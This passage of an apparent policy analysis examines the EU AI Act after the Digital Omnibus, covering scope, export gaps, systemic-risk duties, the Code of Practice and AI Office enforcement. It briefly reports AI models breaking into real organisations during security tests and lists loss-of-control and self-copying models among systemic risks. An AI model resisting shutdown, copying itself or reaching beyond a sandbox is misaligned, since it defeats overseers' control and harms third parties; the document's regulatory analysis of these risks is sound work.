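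If the Dutch company builds its hiring tool on an OpenAI model, a national authority supervises it. If OpenAI sold its own hiring tool, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI, and national authorities would supervise the employers who used the tool. The harm to rejected applicants would be the same in both cases. The European Union says the change will make supervision more coherent, since the AI Office already supervises the models themselves. A national authority that suspects a breach in a system the AI Office supervises can ask the Office to act, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

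### Later deadlines and older systems

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The Omnibus delayed the start for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The stated reasons are late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Companies would struggle to prove that they meet unfinished standards, but the delay means applicants will wait longer for protection.

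Some people may wait much longer for protection, because the duties don't apply to a system already on the market unless its design changes significantly. This exemption covers the type and model, so it includes copies sold later. A company that sells its hiring tool to one employer in November 2027 can sell the same design to a thousand more in 2030 without meeting the new requirements. Providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

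The exemption gives companies a reason to rush products out before the deadline and avoid improving them afterwards. How much this matters depends partly on what counts as a significant change. If retraining a hiring tool on new data counts, most tools will probably lose the exemption within a few years.

Applicants have some protection in the meantime. The ban on employment discrimination applies whether a person or a program makes the decision, and the Act leaves it in place. But an applicant usually has to suspect discrimination before she can sue, and it's hard to suspect software that she never sees. The Act is meant to ensure that discrimination in the software is found before she applies.

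### Why the Union regulates local harms

Portugal could protect its own applicants from biased hiring software without the Union's help. The Union's main legal reason for stepping in is trade.

The preamble to the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) notes that some member states were already considering their own AI rules, and that different rules could fragment the internal market. The Act's main legal basis is therefore Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the Union harmonise national laws to make the internal market work. Article 16 of the same treaty, on personal data, is the basis only for the rules on three police uses: remote biometric identification, assessing the risk that individuals pose, and sorting people by biometric data.

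The legal basis matters because the EU has only the powers its treaties give it. In 2000, the EU's Court of Justice annulled a directive banning most tobacco advertising. The Court held that the predecessor of Article 114 gave no general power to regulate the market, so a law based on it had to genuinely remove obstacles to trade or distortions of competition. A law that does this can also aim for a high level of health and safety protection. The EU could not have relied on Article 114 merely by showing that biased software is harmful.

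A common rule can save companies money. Suppose it costs €200,000 (an invented figure) to test and document a hiring tool for one set of rules. A company that had to repeat the whole process for 27 countries would pay €5.4 million, which might keep a small company out of most of them. In practice the tests would overlap, so the saving would be smaller, but it could still be large enough to justify a common rule for a harm that doesn't cross borders.

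The drawback is that member states lose some freedom to set their own rules. The Act stops them from restricting the development, sale or use of AI systems unless it explicitly allows the restriction. A country that wants much stricter rules for AI credit scoring can't simply add them. An exception for employment lets countries keep or introduce rules more favorable to workers, but it is less clear whether job applicants count as workers.

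This also changes how the prevention test applies inside the Union. Before the Act, Portugal could have banned hiring software as it saw fit. Now it cannot simply forbid a tool that meets the Act's requirements, so Portuguese applicants' protection depends partly on what the Union has decided. The harm is still contained at the level of the Union.

### Where the Act applies

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the Omnibus left the main tests for the Act's reach unchanged. Under Article 2, the Act applies to providers who place systems on the Union market, wherever those providers are, and to deployers in the Union. It also applies to providers and deployers elsewhere if someone uses the system's output in the Union. This last rule prevents a company from avoiding the Act by running the software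 abroad and sending only the results to Europe.

| Situation | Does the Act apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An American company sells the hiring tool to an Irish employer | Yes | The company places it on the Union market |
| An Indian company ranks applicants on its own computers and sends the list to an Irish employer | Yes | The employer uses the output in the Union |
| A German employer uses the tool in Germany to choose staff for its office in Brazil | Yes | The deployer is in the Union |
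| A German company sells the tool only to Brazilian employers, who use it in Brazil | No | The sale, the deployer and the use of the output are all outside the Union |

Article 2 also lists "affected persons that are located in the Union" among those to whom the Act applies. This category depends on location rather than citizenship, so it includes a Brazilian in Lisbon but not a Portuguese citizen in São Paulo.

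Statewatch's *EU's secretive security AI plans need critical democratic scrutiny* objects that the Act does not apply to individuals outside the EU. That is a fair reading of the clause on affected persons, but people abroad can still benefit from the duties on companies and public bodies. Suppose a woman in Kenya applies for a visa to France, and French officials use AI to examine her application. The deployer is in the Union and uses the output there, so the system will eventually have to meet the high-risk requirements. She has less protection if something goes wrong, because her right to an explanation may depend on being in the Union.

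The Omnibus added a ban that can also help people abroad. From 2 December 2026, a company may not offer an AI system in the Union that is meant to make sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent. It also may not offer a system that lacks adequate safeguards and can foreseeably make such deepfakes without significant technical changes. The person in the picture need not be in Europe, so the safeguards can protect a woman in Malaysia from users in France. The ban on *use* is narrower because it applies only to deployers, and under the Act someone who uses AI for purely personal purposes is not a deployer. A schoolboy who makes a fake nude of a classmate therefore falls under criminal law instead of this ban.

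The rules may also benefit people outside the EU, because a company that finds it expensive to maintain two versions of a hiring tool may sell the European one everywhere. Legal scholars call this the *Brussels effect*. It is less certain for bias than for something like the safety of a charger, because a tool that treats European applicants fairly may still treat Brazilian applicants unfairly.

The Act does define something much like a spillover harm. AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), an unofficial copy of the original law, includes the term *widespread infringement*. One form of this is a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in at least two member states other than the one where it began or where the responsible company is based. Providers must report such a breach within two days. Harm from a French company's software could meet this definition if the victims were in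 Spain and Italy, but not if they were in Morocco and Senegal.

### Selling abroad what the Union bans

The Act bans the sale and use of certain systems in the Union, including software for social scoring. It doesn't ban European companies from making such software and selling it elsewhere. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems also don't apply to those made only for export.

While lawmakers were still negotiating the Act, Amnesty International's statement *Lawmakers reluctant to stop EU companies profiting from surveillance and abuse* called this a "flagrant double-standard". Amnesty said that companies in France, Sweden and the Netherlands had produced digital surveillance systems that China used in its mass surveillance of Uyghurs, and that police in occupied East Jerusalem used cameras from a Dutch company.

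More recent criticism comes from 7amleh, a Palestinian digital-rights group, which published *How EU Funding and Exports of High-risk AI Systems* in March 2026. Its director described the research a month later in *Research reveals that EU AI rules stop at its borders* (Nashif, 2026), on the news site Global Voices. The article describes three ways European money or technology reaches governments and armed forces in the Middle East and North Africa: the EU funds border surveillance through migration agreements, supports companies through research and investment programs, and lets European companies export directly.

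Only direct exports are a gap in the AI Act itself. Nashif writes that companies sell facial recognition and other biometric tools to governments in the region without any binding duty to investigate the effects on human rights. His most detailed figures concern public funding. For example, the European Defence Fund gave more than €15 million to Intracom Defense, which is 94.5% owned by a state-owned Israeli arms manufacturer, and the European Investment Fund committed €21.2 million to a fund that invested in the Israeli spyware company Paragon Solutions. This funding may well deserve scrutiny, but a rule on AI exports would not stop it.

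Nashif wants the Act extended to exports, which could cover a facial recognition system that a European company sells to a foreign city. But the Act exempts military and national security uses, even inside the Union. Unless lawmakers also removed that exemption, the extension would do little about AI that armies use to choose targets, another of his concerns.

#### Should importing countries decide for themselves?

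The best reply to these critics is that each country should decide what its own people may buy and use. The Act's stated aim is to protect against the harmful effects of AI systems "in the Union". If a German company offers Brazil a hiring tool that Europe considers too risky, Brazil can weigh the benefits and dangers for Brazilians and refuse the tool if it disagrees with the company. By the tests of location, permission and prevention, the harm is local to Brazil. A European export ban would let a legislature that Brazilians don't elect make the decision for them.

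This works well for hiring software and most consumer products, but badly when the buyer is a government that wants to use the system against its own people. The harm still stays within that country, so the case for an export rule rests on whether Europeans should profit from the abuse and on human rights, which are also the basis for a treaty on local harms.

An export ban might achieve little if the government could buy a similar system elsewhere. If other suppliers replaced 80% of the banned sales with equally good software, the ban would prevent at most about 20% of the harm from those sales. Some people would still support it, arguing that a company shouldn't take part in an abuse just because someone else would.

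The Union does restrict other exports to protect people abroad. Under its powers over trade, it bans the export of gallows, electric chairs and other equipment that has no practical use except execution or torture. Its Dual-Use Regulation requires licenses to export some surveillance technology, though not everything that the AI Act bans or treats as high-risk. Article 114 is about the internal market, but the Union could use other powers to restrict AI exports.

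A milder option would be to tell the importing country what it is buying. The Union already does something like this for certain dangerous chemicals that it bans or severely restricts at home. The exporter must notify the importing country and, for some chemicals, get its consent. A similar rule for AI would leave the decision to Brazil while giving its regulators the results of European tests. It would most help governments that want to protect their people but lack the staff to test the software, though it would do almost nothing for people whose own government is buying the software.

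## The EU's systemic-risk obligations and what they cover

The EU AI Act specifies what the provider of a hiring tool must check, but it can't do the same for a general-purpose model, which has no single purpose. It therefore places a separate set of duties on the providers of the most capable models, and these duties depend on *systemic risk*. They cover help with biological weapons, but also harms that occur entirely within the EU.

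### Four conditions for a systemic risk

Under Article 3(65), in the European Commission's online text, a systemic risk has to meet four conditions:

- It is specific to the *high-impact capabilities* of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the Union market.
- That impact comes from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
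- It can spread at scale along the *value chain*, the series of companies that develop a model, build on it and use the results.

None of these conditions depends on whether the harm crosses the Union's border. Suppose European hospitals come to rely on a very capable model, a flaw in it leads them to give patients the wrong drugs, and no hospital elsewhere uses it. The harm stays within the Union, which allowed the model and could have kept it out, but it could still be a systemic risk.

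The condition about high-impact capabilities most clearly separates an outbreak from a biased hiring tool. A weak model adds little to what a would-be attacker can find on the internet, so the danger depends on the model's capability. Bias doesn't depend on capability in the same way. The pymetrics software scored simple online games, and it still recommended Black applicants less often than white ones. But one could argue that employers will hand over whole hiring decisions only to a very capable model, so the scale of the bias would also depend on capability. The definition leaves open how strictly to read "specific".

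The definition also measures a model's capability against that of the most advanced models, which keep improving. A model that was among the best in 2025 may be far behind by 2028, although it can still give the same dangerous advice. Read literally, the definition could release such a model from the rules just because better ones exist.

The reference to the market reflects the Act's main legal basis, the Union's power over its internal market. Market impact is an awkward measure of a pandemic, although a disease that closed workplaces across Europe would clearly qualify. A model can also affect the market through its reach alone, without any of the listed effects, but some harm must still be possible for there to be a risk in the Act's sense.

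The value-chain condition fits common-source harm best, because a fault in one model spreads along the chain to every product that inherits it. It fits an outbreak less well, because a virus spreads from person to person and the attacker may have used a single chatbot. The best reply is probably that the dangerous ability itself spreads along the chain, since every company that builds on the model may pass that ability on to its users.

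### Which models the rules cover

A regulator can't easily apply these conditions to every new model, so the Act uses a shortcut. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model counts as having systemic risk if tests and benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that it has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ *floating-point operations*, which are single pieces of arithmetic, such as multiplications.

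A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations at six times the number of parameters (the weights that the model learns) multiplied by the number of tokens (the short pieces of text it learns from). A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text would need about

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵

operations, which is just over the threshold. The calculation doesn't end with the main training run. According to the Act's recitals, the numbered explanations before its articles, the total also includes later fine-tuning and the production of artificial training data. The recitals, in the text from the Council of the European Union, call computation one of the relevant approximations of a model's capabilities.

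The computation threshold is a rough approximation, because a company that finds a more efficient training method can build an equally capable model with less computation. It also doesn't account for what the model has learned. A model just below the threshold that trained heavily on virology could be more dangerous than one just above it that trained mostly on film scripts. The threshold's main advantage is that a company can estimate the computation before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model. The Commission can change the number, but it is still 10²⁵ in the version of the Act that includes the July 2026 amendments.

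#### Contesting the presumption

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the high-impact condition, or after learning that it will. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider can argue in the same notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission rejects the argument if the evidence is too weak, and the duties then apply.

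The evidence has to concern what the model can do, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). A provider might show that its model performs much worse than the leading ones despite the computation used to train it. Showing only that the provider has few customers in Europe presumably wouldn't be enough.

#### Designation by the Commission

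The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act's criteria, reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the computation, and the types of input and output the model handles. For models behind AI agents, the Commission says that autonomy and tool use can be decisive.

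Annex XIII also considers users, presuming that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union have access to it. This is the only criterion that mentions a place, but it concerns the model's customers, and the people the model could harm may live elsewhere.

A scientific panel can prompt a designation by sending the AI Office a formal alert. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only if it has new reasons.

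Publishing a model's weights does not exempt its provider from the systemic-risk obligations. The Act exempts providers of open-source models from some of the ordinary documentation duties, but not if the model poses systemic risk. The recitals add that early notice to the Commission is especially important for open-source models, since safety measures may be harder to apply after release.

### What providers have to do

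Providers of these models have the same duties as other general-purpose providers, such as keeping technical documentation, and four more under *Article 55*:

- *Evaluation:* They must test the model by standardised, up-to-date methods. This includes *adversarial testing*, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do something harmful.
- *Risk reduction:* They must assess and reduce possible systemic risks "at Union level", including the sources of those risks.
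- *Incident reporting:* They must keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.
- *Cybersecurity:* They must adequately protect the model and the physical equipment that holds it.

The words "at Union level" appear only in the duty to reduce risks, and they leave unclear how much a provider has to consider harm outside the EU. That duty explicitly includes risks from developing a model as well as from selling and using it, so a provider would have to consider what a model might do during its own tests.

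Cybersecurity matters here partly because someone who steals a model's weights can undo every other safeguard. A provider can make its chatbot refuse questions about pathogens, but a thief can remove the refusals and run the model privately. The recitals mention accidental leaks and unauthorised releases as well as theft.

#### The risks in Recital 110

Article 55 itself doesn't list the systemic risks. Recital 110 gives examples, and although a recital can't create a duty, courts and regulators use recitals to interpret the law. It starts with broad effects, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, serious damage to public health, damage to democratic processes, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It then lists risks that "international approaches" have identified:

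- deliberate misuse, and control problems in models that don't follow human intent;
- lower barriers to making chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- help with cyberattacks, for example by finding weaknesses in software;
- control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure;
- models that copy themselves or train other models;
- harmful bias and discrimination;
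- disinformation and harm to privacy;
- events that set off a chain reaction affecting up to a whole city, field of activity or community.

This list covers the AI-assisted outbreak, the biased hiring tool, and a disaster confined to one city. Lawmakers who wanted the duties to cover only spillover harms would have had little reason to include discrimination, which is mostly a contained harm.

There is still a practical reason to include bias. If hundreds of products inherit the same bias from one model, finding and fixing it in the model may take less work than doing so in each product, and only the model's provider can easily fix the model. This efficiency argument would hold even if all the products were sold and used in a single country.

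### How the Code of Practice narrows the list

A provider can't thoroughly assess everything in Recital 110, but the Code of Practice makes the task more manageable. Independent experts prepared the voluntary Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the member states' AI Board consider the Code an adequate way to show compliance.

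Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't on the Commission's list of signatories. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show in some other way that they meet them.

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) names four risks that signatories must always assess:

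- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks:* the model enables attacks or accidents, for instance by making weapons much easier to develop.
- *Loss of control:* people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- *Cyber offence:* the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- *Harmful manipulation:* the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or important decision-makers.

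These four don't include discrimination or privacy. Yoshua Bengio helped lead the work on the Code and also chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, so the overlap in the dangers both documents emphasise isn't independent confirmation that these are the right ones.

#### Finding other risks

Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond the four that the Code specifies. They start by listing risks that the model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. The Code suggests many examples, including discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage, concentration of power and sexual images made without consent. Signatories then examine the nature and sources of each risk to decide whether it is systemic.

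Three characteristics are essential, and they repeat the Act's conditions on capabilities, market impact and spread. Six others count in favor of calling a risk systemic:

- it grows with the model's capabilities;
- it grows with the model's reach;
- it can strike faster than people can respond;
- it can set off further risks;
- it is hard or impossible to reverse;
- a few people or events can cause a disproportionate amount of harm.

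An outbreak has most of these characteristics. None of them concerns how much of the harm would fall abroad.

Companies might use a provider's model to sort CVs, and the model might rank women too low. The Code includes discrimination in its list of examples and discriminatory bias in its list of possible sources of systemic risk, so the provider should at least consider this risk. The harm could reach many employers. But the provider could argue that older and weaker software has the same fault, so the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities. If the AI Office accepted that argument, the provider wouldn't have to give this risk the full assessment that it must carry out for biological weapons.

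The Code therefore moves bias from Recital 110's list of systemic risks to a list of candidate risks. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, likewise distinguishes the four compulsory risks from others that providers are expected to find. Bias hasn't dropped out altogether. When the Commission described the duties in August 2026, it listed threats to fundamental rights alongside the four risks, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

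#### From a list of risks to a decision

For each systemic risk, the provider writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, gathers evidence, tests the model and estimates the risk. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the provider must add safeguards and assess the model again.

Testers must try to draw out as much of the model's capability as a real attacker could, and they should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most risks. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one that has already passed or the provider has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

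The weak point is that the provider sets its own limits for acceptable risk. It must describe and justify them in a document called a *framework*, which the AI Office receives in full. But a company that wants to release a model has an interest in finding the risk acceptable, and the Code sets no numerical limit, such as a maximum yearly chance of an outbreak.

The Code is more specific about theft. It describes one type of attacker to defend against as a group roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals, with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A major state's intelligence service could commit much more than that.

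### Which incidents providers must report

The Code sets a deadline for the first report on a serious incident. The deadline depends on the harm and runs from when the provider learns that its model was involved.

| What the model directly or indirectly led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
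| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of Union law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A provider must report an incident, even without proof, if it suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model was a cause. It must send an update at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and then a final report within 60 days.

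These categories are much broader than the four compulsory risks. They include a single death, so a provider would have to report a user's suicide if its chatbot had contributed to it, even though the harm would not be on the scale of a catastrophe. The Code also counts cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention separately.

Most of the categories have no geographic limit. If a man in Brazil dies after following a model's medical advice, his death is still "a death of a person", so the duty to report seems to apply. The exception is fundamental rights, where the Code covers only breaches of Union law. A Brazilian employer who uses the model to reject women in Brazil will usually not have broken Union law, so the provider would have nothing to report under that category.

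The wording of the Code's reporting deadlines doesn't support limiting reports to harm in the EU, though a provider could argue for that limit because the Code's stated aim is to protect people against harmful effects of AI "in the Union". Reports from abroad would also help a regulator learn about a model's dangers, since a model that helps attackers damage a power grid in Chile could do the same in Portugal.

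Signatories send reports to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities in the EU. If a model covered by the Code had caused a serious breach of Australia's Medicare portal, the signatory would have had five days to tell the AI Office, but the Code's reporting rules would not have required it to tell Australia.

### When the duties begin

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but models on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

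The duties for each new model begin well before release. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, issued on 18 July 2025, a model's lifecycle starts with its large pre-training run, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports. *Pre-training* is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. The lifecycle also includes everything the provider does to the model afterwards. The duties to assess risk and protect the model apply throughout that lifecycle, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a law firm's analysis.

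Suppose a company that has signed the Code learns on 1 March that its next model will pass the threshold. It must notify the Commission by 15 March. If it notifies on that day, it must have its framework in place by 12 April and at least two weeks before release. During training it carries out lighter tests at points chosen in advance, such as each time the computation doubles. It completes the full assessment before placing the model on the market and keeps monitoring it afterwards.

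The EU's systemic-risk obligations take effect long before a model is sold, so the AI Office may learn about a dangerous model while the company can still change it. They also require the company to protect the model from theft while it exists only on the company's own computers.

#### Models that a company keeps for itself

The Act is less clear about what happens if the company never releases the model. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. According to the recitals, the duties should apply once a model is on the market. On this reading, a company could train an extremely dangerous model, use it only for research, and never come under the rules.

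The obligations can arguably be read more widely. The recitals exempt some models that companies use purely internally, but add that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines also includes models used for internal processes if those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect the rights of people in the Union. A model that writes most of the code for a company's commercial chatbot might meet the first condition.

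If OpenAI later offered the internal research model behind the Hugging Face incident in the Union, the July tests would count as part of the model's life under the guidelines, so the duties to control risk during development would cover them. If OpenAI never offered the model, it could say that the research exclusion applied. Because coverage depends on what a company does with a model after an accident, the duties are not much use for preventing one.

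It is harder to argue that the research exclusion applies to a model already on sale. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that three of its Claude models had broken into real organisations during security tests, because a mistake had left the test environments connected to the internet. The exclusion would no longer cover any of those models that Anthropic was already offering in the Union.

### Enforcement by the AI Office

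For the first year, the AI Office could do little to a provider that ignored its duties, because the Office's enforcement powers only began on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, order a provider to correct a problem and impose fines. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate models before release and restrict access to the market.

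The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Most breaches of the high-risk duties carry the same limits, so a provider faces the same maximum fine for neglecting the risk of a pandemic as for neglecting the risk of biased hiring.

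That makes fines a weak deterrent against a catastrophe, since €600 million is tiny compared with the damage from a global outbreak. An order to withdraw a model could cost a provider more. *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (Help Net Security, 2026) quotes Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, who expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. The AI Office's leverage comes mostly from the size of the European market, so a company that sells nothing there has little to lose.

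Members of the public have a smaller role than under the high-risk rules, because the AI Office's public complaints tool excludes the duties on general-purpose models. Companies that build on a model can complain about its provider, and people with inside knowledge can report the provider anonymously. These two groups are probably the most likely to notice a hidden danger in a model.

#### The first requests for information

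The AI Office used its new powers within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests for information. One covered safety and security, including outside evaluations, protection of the models and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

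Mondaq dates the AI Office's first requests for information to 29 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He adds that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55. A provider that gives incorrect or misleading answers risks a fine, and if the answers aren't good enough, the AI Office can run its own tests on the model.

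In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said at a summit in Dublin that the Commission's safety requests dealt with security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by the broadcaster Euronews, says that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about the summer's break-ins. The AI Office had decided that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient.

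Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents, according to the same report. The AI Office's questions don't settle this, since a regulator may need the answers to find out whether it has jurisdiction, such as which models took part, whether the company had already offered them in the Union, and what it planned to do with those it had not. Neither Mätzler's article of 2 December nor the earlier reports mention a fine or an order to withdraw a model.

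## Whether the EU's division follows the distinction

The high-risk rules mostly deal with contained harms, and the four risks that the Code of Practice makes compulsory are mostly spillovers. This closely matches the distinction, but the Act's definitions and the dangers it misses suggest that lawmakers divided AI by its type and capability rather than by how far its harms spread.

### Where each risk belongs

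The table treats the Union as one jurisdiction. It sorts the eight areas of Annex III and the four risks that the Code requires providers to assess by the tests of location, permission and prevention. A risk that is partly local and partly cross-border appears twice.

| | Contained | Spillover |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses | Biometrics; education; employment; essential services; law enforcement; justice and democracy; most critical infrastructure | Migration, asylum and border control; infrastructure that also serves people outside the Union |
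| Compulsory systemic risks | Manipulation of a chatbot's own users | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; manipulation of people in other countries |

In six of the eight high-risk areas, the people at risk mostly live where the organisation using the AI operates. Schools grade their own pupils, banks score their own customers, and employers mostly hire people who live nearby. Police forces and courts deal with people in their own territory, and a face-recognition camera scans whoever walks past it. A campaign tool meant to sway European voters damages a European election. The EU allows all these systems, though it could ban any of them.

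Critical infrastructure can cause both local and cross-border harm. A fault in the software that runs a city's water supply hurts that city, but electricity grids connect the EU to countries outside it, such as Switzerland and Ukraine. In 2003, the failure of power lines in Switzerland set off a blackout across nearly all of Italy. An AI error in an Italian control room could presumably cause trouble in Switzerland too. The Swiss could protect themselves by cutting the connection, but they would give up a lot by doing so.

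The Act's treatment of border control clearly departs from the distinction. When a woman in Kenya applies for a French visa, she lives outside the Union, France has allowed the AI that examines her application, and no Kenyan law can change how France uses it. The harm is a spillover by all three tests. The Act still puts border-control AI in the same category as exam-grading AI, because both threaten fundamental rights.

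The Act's rules on border control are weaker than its other rules in one respect, as we would expect if governments neglect outsiders. The Act normally requires two people to separately confirm a match from a system that recognises people at a distance before anyone acts on it. Kaminski and Selbst point out an exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which applies where the requirement is deemed disproportionate under Union or national law. But the exception also covers police work among the Union's own residents, so it's weak evidence that lawmakers cared less about foreigners.

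Among the compulsory systemic risks, an engineered virus, an AI that nobody can shut down and a hacker's program can all hurt people whose governments never allowed the model. Manipulation is less clear, because a government can restrict a company's chatbot that misleads people in its country, but has no such control over a model that a foreign government uses to flood its election with propaganda.

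Nine of the twelve risks are therefore where the distinction would put them, two belong on both sides, and one is in the wrong place. This count depends on using the Code's short list. Recital 110, the Act's list of examples of systemic risk, also includes bias, harm to privacy and disasters confined to one city. Bias is a contained harm from a common source. Privacy is harder to place. If a model has learned personal details from a Brazilian woman's old web posts, Brazil can keep the model off its market, but it couldn't have stopped a foreign company from copying the posts, and people elsewhere can still ask the model about her.

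### Spillover risks that escape both sets of rules

Some AI could do serious damage abroad without falling under either set of duties. One example is a model that specialises in biology. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, learned from DNA and can write new genetic sequences. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the usual rule of thumb, this took about

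6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴

operations, roughly a fifth of the number at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants. Another team might include them, or train the published model further on them.

Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, a legal critique of how the Act uses systemic risk, objects that the computation threshold rests on the false assumption that models below it are safe. However, lowering the threshold wouldn't be enough to cover a model like Evo 2, because the systemic-risk duties apply only to general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines give a rough test for these, which is whether a model can produce language or turn text into images or video, and a model that writes only DNA can't. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, but only general-purpose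 ones.

The high-risk rules don't fill the gap, because Annex III has no area for biological research and the Commission can add uses only within the eight existing areas. Closing the gap would probably take a new law.

The Act still offers some indirect protection, because a novice would probably need a general-purpose model to operate a specialised one, and providers that follow the Code have to consider what tools their models can use. An expert would need less help and could do more harm with a biological model alone.

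The Act also excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, but for a different reason. According to *Risk without borders*, an analysis from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, they are excluded because defence and national security are the member states' responsibility. An autonomous weapon that kills people in another country causes a clear cross-border harm. But lawmakers left such weapons out because of the limits of the EU's powers, so the exclusion is little evidence of which dangers they thought most serious.

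### Three explanations of the division

Lawmakers could have arrived at the Act's two kinds of duty in three ways:

- *Spillover:* they separated harms that cross borders from harms that don't.
- *Capability and scale:* they separated the most powerful and far-reaching AI from the rest.
- *Regulated object:* they wrote rules for finished systems first, and added rules for general-purpose models later.

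All three explanations would put a biased hiring tool under the high-risk rules and an AI-assisted outbreak under the systemic-risk rules, so these two examples don't help in choosing between them. The next table uses cases where the explanations give different results. "Yes" means the case would bring systemic-risk duties.

| Case | Spillover | Capability and scale | Regulated object | The Act |
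|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leading general-purpose model gives bad drug advice in many hospitals, all of them in the Union | No | Yes | Yes | Probably yes |
| A specialised biological model helps someone design a virus | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Fraudsters abroad write scam emails with an old, weak general-purpose model | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Narrow software that controls a power grid fails and blacks out a neighboring country | Yes | No | No | No |

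Spillover wrongly predicts the Act's treatment in every case. Capability and scale are wrong only for the biological model, and the regulated object is wrong only for the old model. Together, these last two explanations match the Act in every case. The Act attaches systemic-risk duties to a danger if it comes from a general-purpose model that is among the most capable.

This comparison understates how well spillover matches the Act's division, because it leaves out the ordinary cases, where the match is good. It is still the right comparison for finding out what determines the division. In the ordinary cases, spillover could match the Act simply because very capable models are also the most likely to cause cross-border harm.

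The history of the Act supports the third explanation. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. Kaminski and Selbst write that the drafters inserted provisions on these models into the existing text instead of rewriting it. The new provisions borrowed some of the bill's concepts but used different institutions and methods of enforcement. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, announced its provisions on general-purpose AI in December 2022. According to Carey, the drafters added the concept of systemic risk late. If lawmakers had begun by asking which harms cross borders, they would probably have noticed that the harms from visa decisions do.

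Spillover does seem to have influenced which systemic risks lawmakers and experts listed. Recital 110 takes weapons and loss of control from the dangers that "international approaches" had already identified, and governments tend to discuss a danger internationally when it threatens several of them. The Code's drafters then made it compulsory to assess those dangers and left bias optional. Severity could also explain this choice, since a pandemic would both cross borders and be catastrophic.

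### Who supervises whom

Cross-border spillover explains the choice of supervisors somewhat better. National authorities supervise most AI systems, while the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Kaminski and Selbst write that the AI Act treats these models as "inherently transnational".

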